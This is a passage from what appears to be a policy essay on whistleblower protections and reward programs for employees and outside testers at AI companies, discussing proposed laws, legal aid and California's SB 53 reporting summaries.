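Some of these steps need very little new law. Sayidali and colleagues think a single sentence defining clawback as retaliation would settle the matter. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to prohibit agreements that discourage reporting, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. They also want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California's already does. For employees on work visas, they propose temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is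 pending. Without it, an employee who is fired may have to leave the country soon afterward, while an award could take four years to arrive.

Legal aid is also good value because the insider receives it before taking the risk. At a 10% chance of success, $50,000 of free legal advice is worth as much to an insider as the prospect of a $500,000 award. AIWI already offers defense grants and introduces insiders to lawyers, who often work for free. Beri and Baker also want an AI whistleblower office to give advice, because employees may not know whether what they saw is a violation.

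Awards can still go to people these protections don't cover. AI companies rely on outside researchers, some of them unpaid, to test their models. A company cannot fire these testers, but it can cut off their access. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal bills do not cover them. The SEC's program has always paid outsiders, and a reward program for AI could too.

California may soon provide some evidence on how well protection works without awards. From January 2027, its Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports that employees make under SB 53. The summaries will not show how many people stayed silent, but almost no reports would suggest that this kind of protection is not enough.
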